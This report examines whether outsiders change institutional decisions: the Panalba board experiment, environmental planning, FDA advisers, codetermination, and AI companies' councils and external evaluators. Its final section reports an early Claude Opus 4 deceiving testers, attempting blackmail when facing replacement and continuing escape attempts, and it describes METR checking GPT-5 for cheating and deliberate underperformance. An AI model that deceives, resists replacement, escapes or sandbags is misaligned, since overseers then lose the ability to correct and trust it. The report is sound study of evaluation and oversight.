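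Large benefits have a similar effect. If Panalba had no substitute, a recall would also deprive patients of treatment. If that treatment were worth more than 16.0 to them, a recall would do more total harm than fighting the ban, even counting every death. A consumer representative would then have to represent both the patients the drug might kill and those it might cure. Someone representing the public in a decision about an AI model would often face the same problem.

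A recall was always the right decision by Armstrong's figures, so the experiment cannot distinguish representatives with better judgement from those who would withdraw any product, good or bad. It is fairly good evidence that a changed board can stop a company from knowingly doing more harm than good, but not that such a board would release a model when releasing it was the better choice.

Armstrong's wider duty would not necessarily protect strangers either. His resolution limited boards to considering groups that contribute to the company, and expressly ruled out serving "the common good or society in general". Panalba's victims were covered because they were customers, but hospital patients harmed by a criminal using an AI model probably would not be, unless they lived near the company.

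An experiment about AI could correct much of this. Boards could decide on several models, including some that would do more good than harm, and experimenters could score them on both wrongly releasing and wrongly withholding models. Every board could see the same evidence about risks and benefits, while the experimenters separately varied its stated duty, the number of outside seats and whether the press would report the votes. Some boards could also receive a new finding from an outside evaluator halfway through the meeting, to test whether information they did not already have changes decisions more than Armstrong's table did. In the Intelligence Rising games, people decided whether to deploy advanced AI, but the games did not compare firms with and without outside representatives.

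Experienced directors would be the best participants, but they are expensive and hard to recruit. Researchers could cheaply simulate thousands of boards with language models to find badly written roles before involving people. But the models would be a poor substitute for directors, because their training data may include accounts of Panalba, their developers have probably trained them to sound responsible, and they have no financial stake in the decision.

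## What has outside participation changed in environmental planning, drug approval and company boards?

Governments have given outsiders a part in decisions for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The best evidence comes from environmental planning in Western democracies, drug approval in the United States and company boards in Europe. None of it concerns a private company deciding whether to release a dangerous product. But these decisions affected real rivers, medicines or jobs, unlike those in the Panalba exercise.

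### Environmental decisions in 22 democracies

Most research on public participation consists of single case studies, which are hard to compare. A team led by Jens Newig at Leuphana University in Germany converted hundreds of them into numerical data. *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The team found more than 2,000 published accounts of public environmental decisions, of which 639 had enough detail to use, and randomly selected 307 of those. These cases ranged from ordinary administrative decisions with little outside involvement to close collaboration with residents, companies and campaigners.

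Three trained readers scored every case separately. They met to correct mistakes but didn't have to agree, and the team averaged their scores, giving more weight to those the readers were confident about. The readers judged each decision against what would have happened to the environment under business as usual. A decision that made no difference scored 0, the best one imaginable scored 4, and the worst scored −4.

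*Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025) gives the example of the River Brent in London, which ran through a concrete channel behind a fence. (Michael Rose is not the Rose who tested company directors.) A plan to restore a short stretch scored 2.6 because it was clearly better than leaving the river alone but covered only part of it. The average decision scored about 0.85.

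The readers also scored who took part, how intensively participants communicated, and how far they could develop and determine the decision, which the researchers call "power delegation". In its main analysis, published in 2023, the team examined 305 cases in 22 democracies and found that all three aspects of participation affected the environmental standard of decisions. Power delegation was the most stable predictor. Participants' own views on the environment also mattered a great deal. More intensive communication was associated with stronger conservation measures, but not with stronger protection of human health.

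These effects are modest. In Rose and colleagues' analysis of 303 of the cases, an increase of one standard deviation in power delegation (roughly the typical distance between a case and the average) raised the result by about 0.2 points, which would move the average decision from 0.85 to 1.05 on a scale that goes up to 4. The margin of error extends almost to zero.

### Agencies that already wanted a good result

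An agency that is determined to clean up a river may also be more likely to invite residents to help plan the cleanup. The plan would then be ambitious with or without the residents, so their participation would look effective even though it had changed nothing.

In *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) told a conference that many features of participation were strongly correlated with better environmental decisions. These correlations largely disappeared once they controlled for the agency's own environmental goals, but power delegation and deliberation (reasoned discussion) still had significant effects.

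The 2023 analysis made the same adjustment but reported that all three aspects of participation still mattered. Both analyses found that power delegation mattered, so that finding is safer. The agency's motives matter at least as much. In Rose and colleagues' figures, an agency whose environmental motive was one standard deviation stronger produced decisions that scored about 0.3 points higher.

The estimate for power delegation also barely changes when researchers control for different factors. Newig and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.18 to 0.21 without controlling for the agency's goals, and Rose and colleagues got the same range when they did control for them. The estimate for deliberation was 0.04 in the earlier analysis, which also controlled for trust and other kinds of communication, but more than 0.3 in the later one. The same database can therefore be used to argue either that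 deliberation works or that it doesn't.

This doesn't prove that handing over power improves decisions. The adjustment for agencies' motives is rough, because the readers had to infer those motives from case studies written by others. Agencies may also hand over power mainly when they expect participants to agree with them. And a case study author who admired the process may have described both the participation and the result too generously, which would create a correlation between them.

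Rose and colleagues also divided the cases by how long the environmental damage would last. Deliberation seemed to matter more for lasting problems, such as nuclear waste, and whether environmental or business interests took part seemed to matter more for shorter ones. But the two estimates for deliberation (0.53 for long-term problems and 0.20 for short-term ones) are both imprecise, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If the difference is real, it would be important for AI, since some of the harm people fear from AI could be permanent.

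The database offers some evidence on whether outsiders help by giving officials new information. Newig and colleagues assessed whether each decision drew on new local knowledge or contained a solution nobody had discussed before. Decisions that did so scored higher, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how the process was run. Participants with more power were also more likely to have their knowledge used in the decision. Outsiders' information may well have helped, then, but mostly when they had enough power to make officials use it.

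The scores measure only environmental effects. A plan that protected a wetland by making hundreds of homes unaffordable could score higher than one that balanced conservation with housing costs, even if the second plan was better for people overall. The research therefore supports the claim that participation can lead to decisions that protect the environment more, but it can't establish that the decisions improved overall.

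### From an agreement to a cleaner river

Rose and colleagues scored decisions by their likely effects, but even a good plan achieves little if nobody carries it out. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the decisions solved or prevented the environmental problems.

Some agreements weakened before they became policy. In *From Participation to Policy-Making*, Challies, Newig and colleagues compared participants' output with the binding decisions that followed. Their early results suggest that the binding decisions were slightly less favourable to the environment. Politicians were less likely to adopt participants' recommendations in "not in my backyard" disputes, where a project benefits many people but harms its neighbours. They followed the recommendations most closely when serious effort had gone into drawing out what participants knew.

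*Pathways to Implementation* (2020) is more encouraging. In the cases it covers, participation seems to help both the decision and its implementation by bringing participants' views closer together and making them better at dealing with the problem. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence again comes from scores that readers gave to published case studies. A plan is also easier to carry out when the people who could obstruct it helped write it, even if their involvement didn't improve it.

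### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug. The committees also include patient, community and industry representatives. The committees' votes don't bind the agency, but the law requires nearly all their meetings to be public.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's eventual decision matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. For new drugs, the result depends on when they checked:

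| Committee's vote | FDA decision matched after one year | FDA decision matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

A year after the votes, the FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable ones about equally often. By November 2022, it had approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. Many of these approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had better evidence, so the FDA was not necessarily overruling its advisers. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. But the FDA rarely called the advisers back to review the new evidence before approving the drug.

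In a few cases, the FDA clearly went against its advisers. They voted that it should wait for trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both without waiting. It also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it, and lost public trust as a result.

### Why agreement isn't influence

An agreement rate of 88% does not prove that the committees influence the FDA, because the agency's staff and the advisers look at the same trials. If two judges never speak to each other, and each reaches the conclusion that the evidence supports 93% of the time, they will agree about 87% of the time as long as they make their mistakes independently.

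Daval and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, may accurately predict what it was going to do anyway, or may sit on committees that the FDA has organised to favour the decision it wants. The FDA has plenty of opportunity to organise committees this way, because it decides which drugs go to a committee, how to word the question and, often, who votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary, chosen by the agency for a particular meeting. Bringing in temporary members can be sensible, since a committee on cancer drugs may need a specialist in one rare tumour, but it also makes the committee less independent of the agency.

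Some committees may have served mainly to make the FDA's decisions look legitimate. According to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, some FDA staff thought the agency sometimes held a meeting to give itself political cover. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets Daval and colleagues' results similarly, arguing that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. However, the agency could also have decided not to reconvene them because it was short of time and confident in the new evidence.

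The long wait after unfavourable votes is better evidence of influence, though still weak. The FDA may have held those drugs back because the advisers objected, or weak trial results may have made both the advisers and the agency hesitate. Researchers could tell these explanations apart if FDA reviewers recorded a provisional decision before each meeting. How often the reviewers changed that decision afterwards, and in which direction, would directly measure the advisers' influence.

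Even that would not tell us whether patients got better drugs. Neither Daval and colleagues nor the study of temporary members tracked patient outcomes. A researcher could check whether drugs approved against advice later had more safety warnings or withdrawals. This would find some of the dangerous drugs that the FDA should have rejected, but not the useful drugs that cautious advisers kept off the market.

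### Advice that the agency can stop asking for

The FDA has been consulting its advisory committees less often. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. In September 2025, KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that the head of the agency's drug centre wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs, which he considered unnecessary and "a tremendous amount of work". STAT counted 14 meetings across all FDA committees in 2025, down from 38 in 2024.

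BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that the agency also rejected its advisers' recommendations more often, in three of seven cases. With so few cases, this could easily be due to chance. If the FDA still followed 88% of votes in the long run, it would disagree with at least three out of seven in about one year in 25. That is unusual enough to suggest a change, but someone looking back over many years would expect to find an occasional year like it.

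BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reported that the FDA's advisory committees would meet again on 30 April 2026, for the first time since July 2025, to consider two cancer drug applications. By July 2026, another committee was voting on treatments for melanoma and a muscle-wasting disease (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). But meetings that had been held for decades had stopped for nine months because the agency's leaders didn't want them, despite the high rate of agreement between the agency and its advisers in earlier years.

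### Workers on company boards

Many European countries require companies to give workers seats on their boards, a system known as codetermination. Workers are insiders, but codetermination is relevant here because it gives a vote to people who don't represent the owners. Economists have studied its effects with much stronger methods than anyone has applied to planning or drug approval.

A large German company has a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. If the company has 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the board. Above 2,000, they elect half, but the shareholders' side has the casting vote.

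Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats, even if they were small. A reform dropped this requirement for corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they grew past 500 employees, but kept it permanently for older ones. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. It also looked at limited liability companies founded at the same times, which the reform didn't affect, to account for anything else that might have changed that summer.

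Worker representation had no detectable effect on wages. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) rules out an increase of more than about 4%, whereas American unions typically raise wages by 10 to 20%. Pay differences within companies didn't change, and neither did the share of revenue that went to workers.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker representatives invested, if anything, slightly more than those without. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted instead that workers would use their power to consume the company's assets, and that investors would then stop lending it money.

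Finland introduced worker representation on boards in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose by more. Companies didn't keep their workforce just below the threshold to avoid the rule, which suggests that their managers didn't find it very burdensome. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their workers, and they usually agree to share more information but give workers less formal power than in the German system. A French reform in 2015 had similar effects to the German and Finnish ones, even though relations between companies and workers are much worse in France.

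Jäger and Schoefer also looked at ten major reforms across 14 European democracies and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or national income. Those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The German and Finnish results are more reliable, because a date or a size threshold determined which companies got worker representatives, rather than the companies' own choice.

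### Why a minority of seats changes little

Jäger and Schoefer think codetermination has small effects partly because workers can nearly always be outvoted. Suppose three of a board's nine members are worker representatives and all three want to delay a product. They need two of the other six to join them, so their votes can decide the outcome only if the owners' directors are divided. In the Panalba exercise, the new representatives had four of the seven seats, so the results may exaggerate what a minority could do.

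Jäger and Schoefer offer two other explanations. Many European managers already consult their workers informally, so a formal seat adds less than it would at a company that ignores them. Unions and labour laws also deal with many of the problems that worker board members might otherwise raise. Neither explanation applies well to an AI company and the general public. People who might be hurt by a future cyber-attack have no union, and few laws protect them before it happens. An outside seat could therefore make more difference at an AI company than a worker's seat does in Germany, although nobody has tested this.

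The research also measures wages, investment and productivity, but not harm to people other than the owners and workers. We therefore can't tell from it whether worker representatives have stopped many dangerous products or none. Workers wouldn't always want to stop a dangerous product, since its profits help pay their wages.

### What carries over to a release decision

When an AI company is already careful, it is hard to tell how much outsiders contribute, as it is with agencies that already wanted a good result. To help settle this, the company's executives could write down what they plan to release, when, and with which safeguards before outside experts report. The FDA doesn't do this. The executives could keep the record secret until after the launch. Comparing it with the final decision would show how much had changed, and an independent reviewer could examine whether the outsiders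 were the reason.

The finding on delegated power is harder to apply to an AI release. The environmental processes took 45 months on average, which gave people time to learn about the problem and find common ground. Outsiders can't do the same in the six weeks Anthropic took between using Mythos Preview internally and announcing it. But they could help write the rules in a company's safety framework, which the company uses for many releases and doesn't have to finish before a launch. This fits the researchers' definition of power delegation fairly well, because the definition covers developing a decision as well as voting on it.

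FDA committees are the closest match to the advisory councils that some AI companies have set up, since both give non-binding advice on technical questions. But a drug company can't approve its own drug. The FDA's advisers report to a regulator that makes no money from sales, whereas an AI company's advisers report to the seller, usually in private. When the FDA approved aducanumab, the public could see that it had rejected its advisers' recommendation, and its reputation suffered. An AI company that rejected its advisers' recommendation in secret would not suffer that damage, so there is no reason to expect it to follow its advisers 88% of the time.

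Advisers on an AI release would also have less evidence than advisers on a drug. Drug companies test a product on patients and report the results in a form that outside doctors know how to read. Without equally settled tests for loss of control, two competent experts may disagree much more often about a model than about a drug, and the company could choose the expert whose answer it preferred.

The European evidence should reassure directors who fear that giving a few board votes to people other than shareholders would ruin the company. It is less reassuring about giving those votes to people outside the company, because a German worker representative who blocks a good product may lose their job as a result, while a representative of hospital patients has no such stake in the company.

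## Do AI companies follow their outside advisers?

The public seldom learns what an AI company's outside advisers said. OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica is an exception, because people who knew about the discussions described them to journalists. The case is one of the clearest known examples of an AI company's advisory council opposing a release, although the main danger was to ChatGPT's own users, including children, rather than to other people.

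### OpenAI's adult mode

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers who study how technology affects mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would meet regularly and advise on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. The company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had already consulted some members informally about parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first, and their comments made the messages that warn parents about a distressed teenager more caring.

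OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults, hours after the company introduced the council. He hadn't told his staff beforehand, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the plan to age limits on films.

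OpenAI missed its December launch date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council, and every member objected. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's description of the members as "unanimous—and furious". The members argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways to reach it. Some ChatGPT users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

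The council was right to worry about minors. OpenAI estimated users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and at one point the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors used ChatGPT every week, so up to 12 million could have opened the erotic chats. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported OpenAI's reply that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but it would then have locked out more adults by mistaking them for minors.

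In early March, OpenAI delayed the launch again. It said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and personal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. In mid-March, Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* reported that the company still hoped to launch in about a month.

On 26 March, news came that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, describes several problems. Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica after years of training them to avoid it. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for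 a "relatively small upside". Staff doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and one senior employee left over it, as Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reported.

### How much did the council cause?

The council does not appear to have persuaded OpenAI in January, because the company kept working on the plan for another two months. The launch was delayed during that time, but the training and age-check problems could explain the delay on their own.

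OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop in late March. It closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, and executives described both products as "side quests" that distracted from coding assistants and other tools for work. None of these reports mentions an objection by the council to Sora, so OpenAI was probably dropping less important products regardless of what its advisers thought. Sriram, who reported the decision for Reuters, wrote that employees and investors had raised concerns, but did not mention the council.

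The council could still have influenced the decision indirectly. The Journal reported the council's objection in mid-March, and OpenAI shelved the feature within about two weeks. If the company had launched adult mode after that, it would have been selling a feature that its own experts were known to have linked to suicide. At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and lawyers in later cases could have used the warning to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was also investigating how chatbots affect children, and people were still angry about sexual deepfakes made with Grok, a rival chatbot, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

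OpenAI's explanation also resembled the council's argument. The company said it lacked evidence about the effects of erotic chats and wanted to do long-term research on emotional attachment. But OpenAI's employees had separately warned about compulsive use and chatbots displacing real relationships, so the idea may not have come from the council.

The council was probably one of several pressures on the company, and its warning seems to have had more effect when newspapers reported it than when the council gave it in the meeting. We can't separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the change in business strategy, because both came in the same fortnight. The problems with training and age checks might have caused another delay even without the council, but an indefinite halt is harder to explain by technical problems alone.

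It is also uncertain whether the decision was an improvement. It kept millions of minors away from a product that might have harmed them, but it also denied adults something legal that many of them wanted. Some of those adults have probably gone to smaller companies that already sell erotic chatbots and get less scrutiny. OpenAI said the evidence on harm was thin. But the age check failed so often that even someone who thought adults should have the feature could easily defend waiting.

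The halt was still in place in September 2026, when adult mode had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has meanwhile built a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers and automatically moves users there if it estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Better separation of adults and minors would remove one obstacle to adult mode, so the company could well return to the idea.

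OpenAI has also kept asking the council to help design its products. In February, a month after the dispute, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the council and a network of doctors had helped develop a "trusted contact" feature for adults. In September the company announced another outside group, described in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, to guide how it reviews and communicates mathematical results. In the known cases where OpenAI readily used the well-being council's advice, the advice was about how to build a safety feature. When the council opposed a product that the chief executive had already promised, the company initially overruled it.

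### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, had a board of outside experts to advise it on AI. In June 2019 the board published a report advising against face recognition on body cameras. The board thought the technology was too unreliable, and that no police force should use it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for people of every race and sex. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

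Other people were pushing Axon in the same direction, so this is a less clear success for advice than it looks. San Francisco had banned its city agencies from using face recognition a month earlier, and California's legislature was considering a ban on its use in police body cameras, which became law that autumn. Axon may have given up a product it would have struggled to sell in the most populous US state. It also hadn't launched the product, so no customers were using it.

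In 2022 Axon listened to the board much less. A majority of the board voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Axon did not consult the board first, according to Schuett and colleagues, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

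The resignations were probably an important reason for the pause, because they showed the public that people who knew the company well, and had been willing to work with it, considered the plan dangerous. But the idea of armed drones in schools had also alarmed many people who had never heard of the board. The board's vote had not prevented the announcement, so again the private advice seems to have had less effect than the public dispute.

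The resignations also ended the board. Later in 2022 Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

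Axon therefore followed the board's 2019 advice for about six years. The trial doesn't necessarily contradict that advice, because the board had objected to face recognition as it was then, and the technology has since improved. But the board had also set conditions for using the technology, and by 2025 the board no longer existed, so it couldn't judge whether Axon had met them.

### Google's external council

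In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on the ethics of its work, including face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Some critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company, and another member withdrew. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

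Google's council gave no advice for the company to follow or ignore. Google changed its mind because of its own employees, who could embarrass the company and were expensive to replace. Outsiders without support from such employees are easy to dismiss. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but it had lost a standing group that could have tracked one issue from year to year.

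The dispute also shows how hard it is to choose outsiders to represent a divided public. A council that included only people whom Google's staff liked would have left out many Americans' views. Google tried to include a prominent conservative, and the council collapsed as a result. Google might have done better to let other organisations nominate members, since critics could then have blamed those organisations instead of treating each choice as Google's endorsement.

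### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can only advise on larger decisions, such as changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding ruling that Meta must remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed it. The board also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

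But a recommendation can also achieve more than a ruling. In February 2024 the board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden, so the binding part of its decision changed nothing. The board also called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent and recommended labelling such material instead of removing it when it broke no other rule. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content and credited the board's feedback. Meta had other reasons to act. Elections were approaching in many countries, and technology companies were already developing shared ways to mark AI-generated images. Still, Meta changed its policy soon after the board's advice and in the direction recommended, which is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's case provides.

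By the end of 2025, Meta's Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. The board bases this count on what Meta publishes and tells it, and separates the changes it can confirm from those for which it has only Meta's word. Meta also publishes its own assessments. Both have an interest in a high figure, which makes the board look effective and Meta look cooperative.

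Like the rate at which the FDA agrees with its drug advisers, the figure doesn't show how often the advice changed a decision. Meta sometimes answers a recommendation by saying that it already does what the board wants, and it may have planned some of the other changes anyway. "Progress" can also fall well short of a finished change. And a simple count gives translating a rule the same weight as a reform that affects millions of accounts.

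In January 2025, Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. Meta could follow most of the board's recommendations and still make one of its most important policy decisions in years without waiting for the board's advice.

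### What made advisers harder to ignore

Axon's board advised against face recognition before the company had promised it to anyone. By contrast, Altman had announced adult mode three months before the council's reported objection, and Axon had announced its drones before asking the board about them. A chief executive who has publicly promised a product has to admit a mistake to follow advice against it. Both companies eventually backed down, but only after the disagreement had become public. Advisers who hear about a plan late may need press coverage to change what they might have changed quietly earlier.

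Publicity puts the most pressure on a company when people can easily picture the danger. Most people understand why a drone with a Taser might be dangerous in a classroom. If advisers warned that a model had become slightly better at hiding its reasoning from its developers, few newspapers would give the story much prominence, and the company could ignore the warning more easily.

Advisers also need to know what the company is doing. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users special treatment. The board had asked about it while reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, but learned how large the system was only after the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents. Advisers on an AI release would be in a similar position if the company showed them its average test results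 but not the worst ones. OpenAI's council could foresee that some minors would get past the age checks, but it needed the company's data to know how many.

Members can resign if a company ignores them, and a resignation does the company more harm if they are well known and explain why they left. But they can do it only once. Axon's members lost access to the company's plans when they resigned to stop one of them, and Axon then replaced the board with a council of its own design. A threat to resign might achieve more than a resignation, since members who persuade the company can stay and advise on later decisions, but it would also be harder for outsiders to detect. The Journal described OpenAI's council as having eight members, but OpenAI's own list had six names by June 2026. The company's announcement doesn't explain the difference, so it isn't clear whether anyone left in protest.

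All four companies chose their first advisers themselves. Those advisers can still disagree with the company, as when every member of OpenAI's council objected, but a company that also chooses the replacements can gradually get a friendlier group. Meta gave up some of this control by putting its board's money in an irrevocable trust and letting the board choose new members after the first round. The trustees, not Meta, can remove members, but not for how they rule. These protections make it safer for the board to disagree with Meta, but they don't require Meta to consult it.

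These cases are known because the press reported them or the company publicised them, so they may not be typical. Suppose companies follow 80 of every 100 pieces of advice, and journalists learn about 10 of the 20 rejections but only two of the 80 acceptances. The public would then know of 12 cases, and the company would have followed the advice in only two of them, or 17%. Companies' own announcements have the opposite bias, since companies tend to publicise the advice they followed, as OpenAI did when it said its council had helped with parental controls. Outsiders can count how often Meta rejects its board's recommendations, because the board publishes them whether or not Meta accepts them, but they can't do this for OpenAI's council.

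## Do outside safety tests change what is released?

Advisers can warn a company that people will get past a safeguard, but external evaluators can test the safeguard and show how. Evaluators have found many flaws, and in several well-documented cases companies changed their safeguards as a result. There is much less evidence that outside tests have stopped or delayed a release.

### What evaluators get

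Before a launch, a company usually gives evaluators remote access to a version of the model and a deadline for results. The time allowed for testing varies a lot. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave its staff and outside testers only days, compared with several months for earlier models. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before the model launched that August.

During those weeks METR had another AI system check GPT-5's reasoning, the working text the model produces before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the check found many cases of cheating but also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion would be unreliable if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, which METR couldn't verify from outside. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm a list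 of assumptions. The answers made METR more confident, though it had to take the company's word for them.

Evaluators get their money from different sources. Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test Claude Opus 4. METR has relied on donations and has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Taxpayers fund the government testers. But even an evaluator that needs no fee depends on the company for access.

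Confidentiality agreements usually limit what evaluators may publish. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's public report on GPT-5. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where announcing a flaw early would help attackers, but the public may then learn of the flaw only after the launch.

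The people who decide on a release learn about outside testers' findings mostly through reports by the company's own staff, so an outside warning may reach them as a paragraph in a staff summary.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had saved partway through training. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and then gave it opportunities to deceive people or undermine their plans. The model deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo didn't think this early version was capable of causing a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

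Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, the day it launched Claude Opus 4. Apollo had tested a different version of the model from the one Anthropic launched, so the launch does not by itself show that the company ignored Apollo's advice.

Anthropic's staff had already seen similar behaviour in the early snapshot. They attributed most of it to a broader tendency of early versions of the model to follow almost any instructions from whoever set them up, including clearly harmful ones. While investigating, they found they had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that dealt with such harmful instructions. They restored it, and made several other changes because the omission wasn't the only cause. The final model very rarely followed such instructions.

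Anthropic also thought Apollo's tests were somewhat artificial. The tests used obviously invented company names, and none gave the model the kind of ordinary instructions most customers would. But Anthropic accepted that the increase in deception since its previous model was highly concerning.

The final model still had some related problems. In Anthropic's own tests, it sometimes took extreme actions, such as attempted blackmail, when engineers in a fictional company were about to replace it. It also tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already started one. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at launch. The company released the model because it thought its security would stop a real attempt, and because the model generally avoided starting one.

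Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model when it published the system card. Its own similar tests led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly as well as others on the market. That may have been right, but a company that trains a model against a known problem can fix the examples it has seen and miss others. Repeating Apollo's tests would have been an obvious way to check.

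Apollo deserves credit for independently confirming a flaw in the early model that the public would otherwise have known about only from Anthropic's description. Apollo may have noticed things that Anthropic had missed, since Anthropic says the findings "largely" matched its own. But Anthropic already knew about the main problem and had a strong reason to fix it, because customers could not safely use a model that would obey anyone. Apollo's warning might have made the repair more urgent, but there is no public evidence that it did.

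There is also no evidence that Apollo changed the decision to release. Anthropic was still training the model, so it probably never planned to sell the snapshot Apollo tested. Apollo's advice against internal use could have had more effect. Anthropic ran pilots of some versions inside and outside the company, but it isn't clear whether that snapshot was one of them or whether Apollo's advice kept it out of the pilots.

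Tests before a release are generally hard to time. If evaluators test early, the company has time to retrain the model, but it will release a different version from the one they tested. If they test the final version, their results apply to the product, but the company has already prepared its launch. Evaluators would need to test both versions to find out whether the company had fixed the problems they found.

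Other outsiders may have influenced the same release more. Anthropic asked outside experts to try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4, and several told the company that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic included this among its reasons for thinking that the model might need the stricter protections its safety framework calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's own tests had also pointed towards stricter safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model required ASL-3 protections, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied them as a precaution. The protections blocked all the harmful answers when staff repeated their biology tests.

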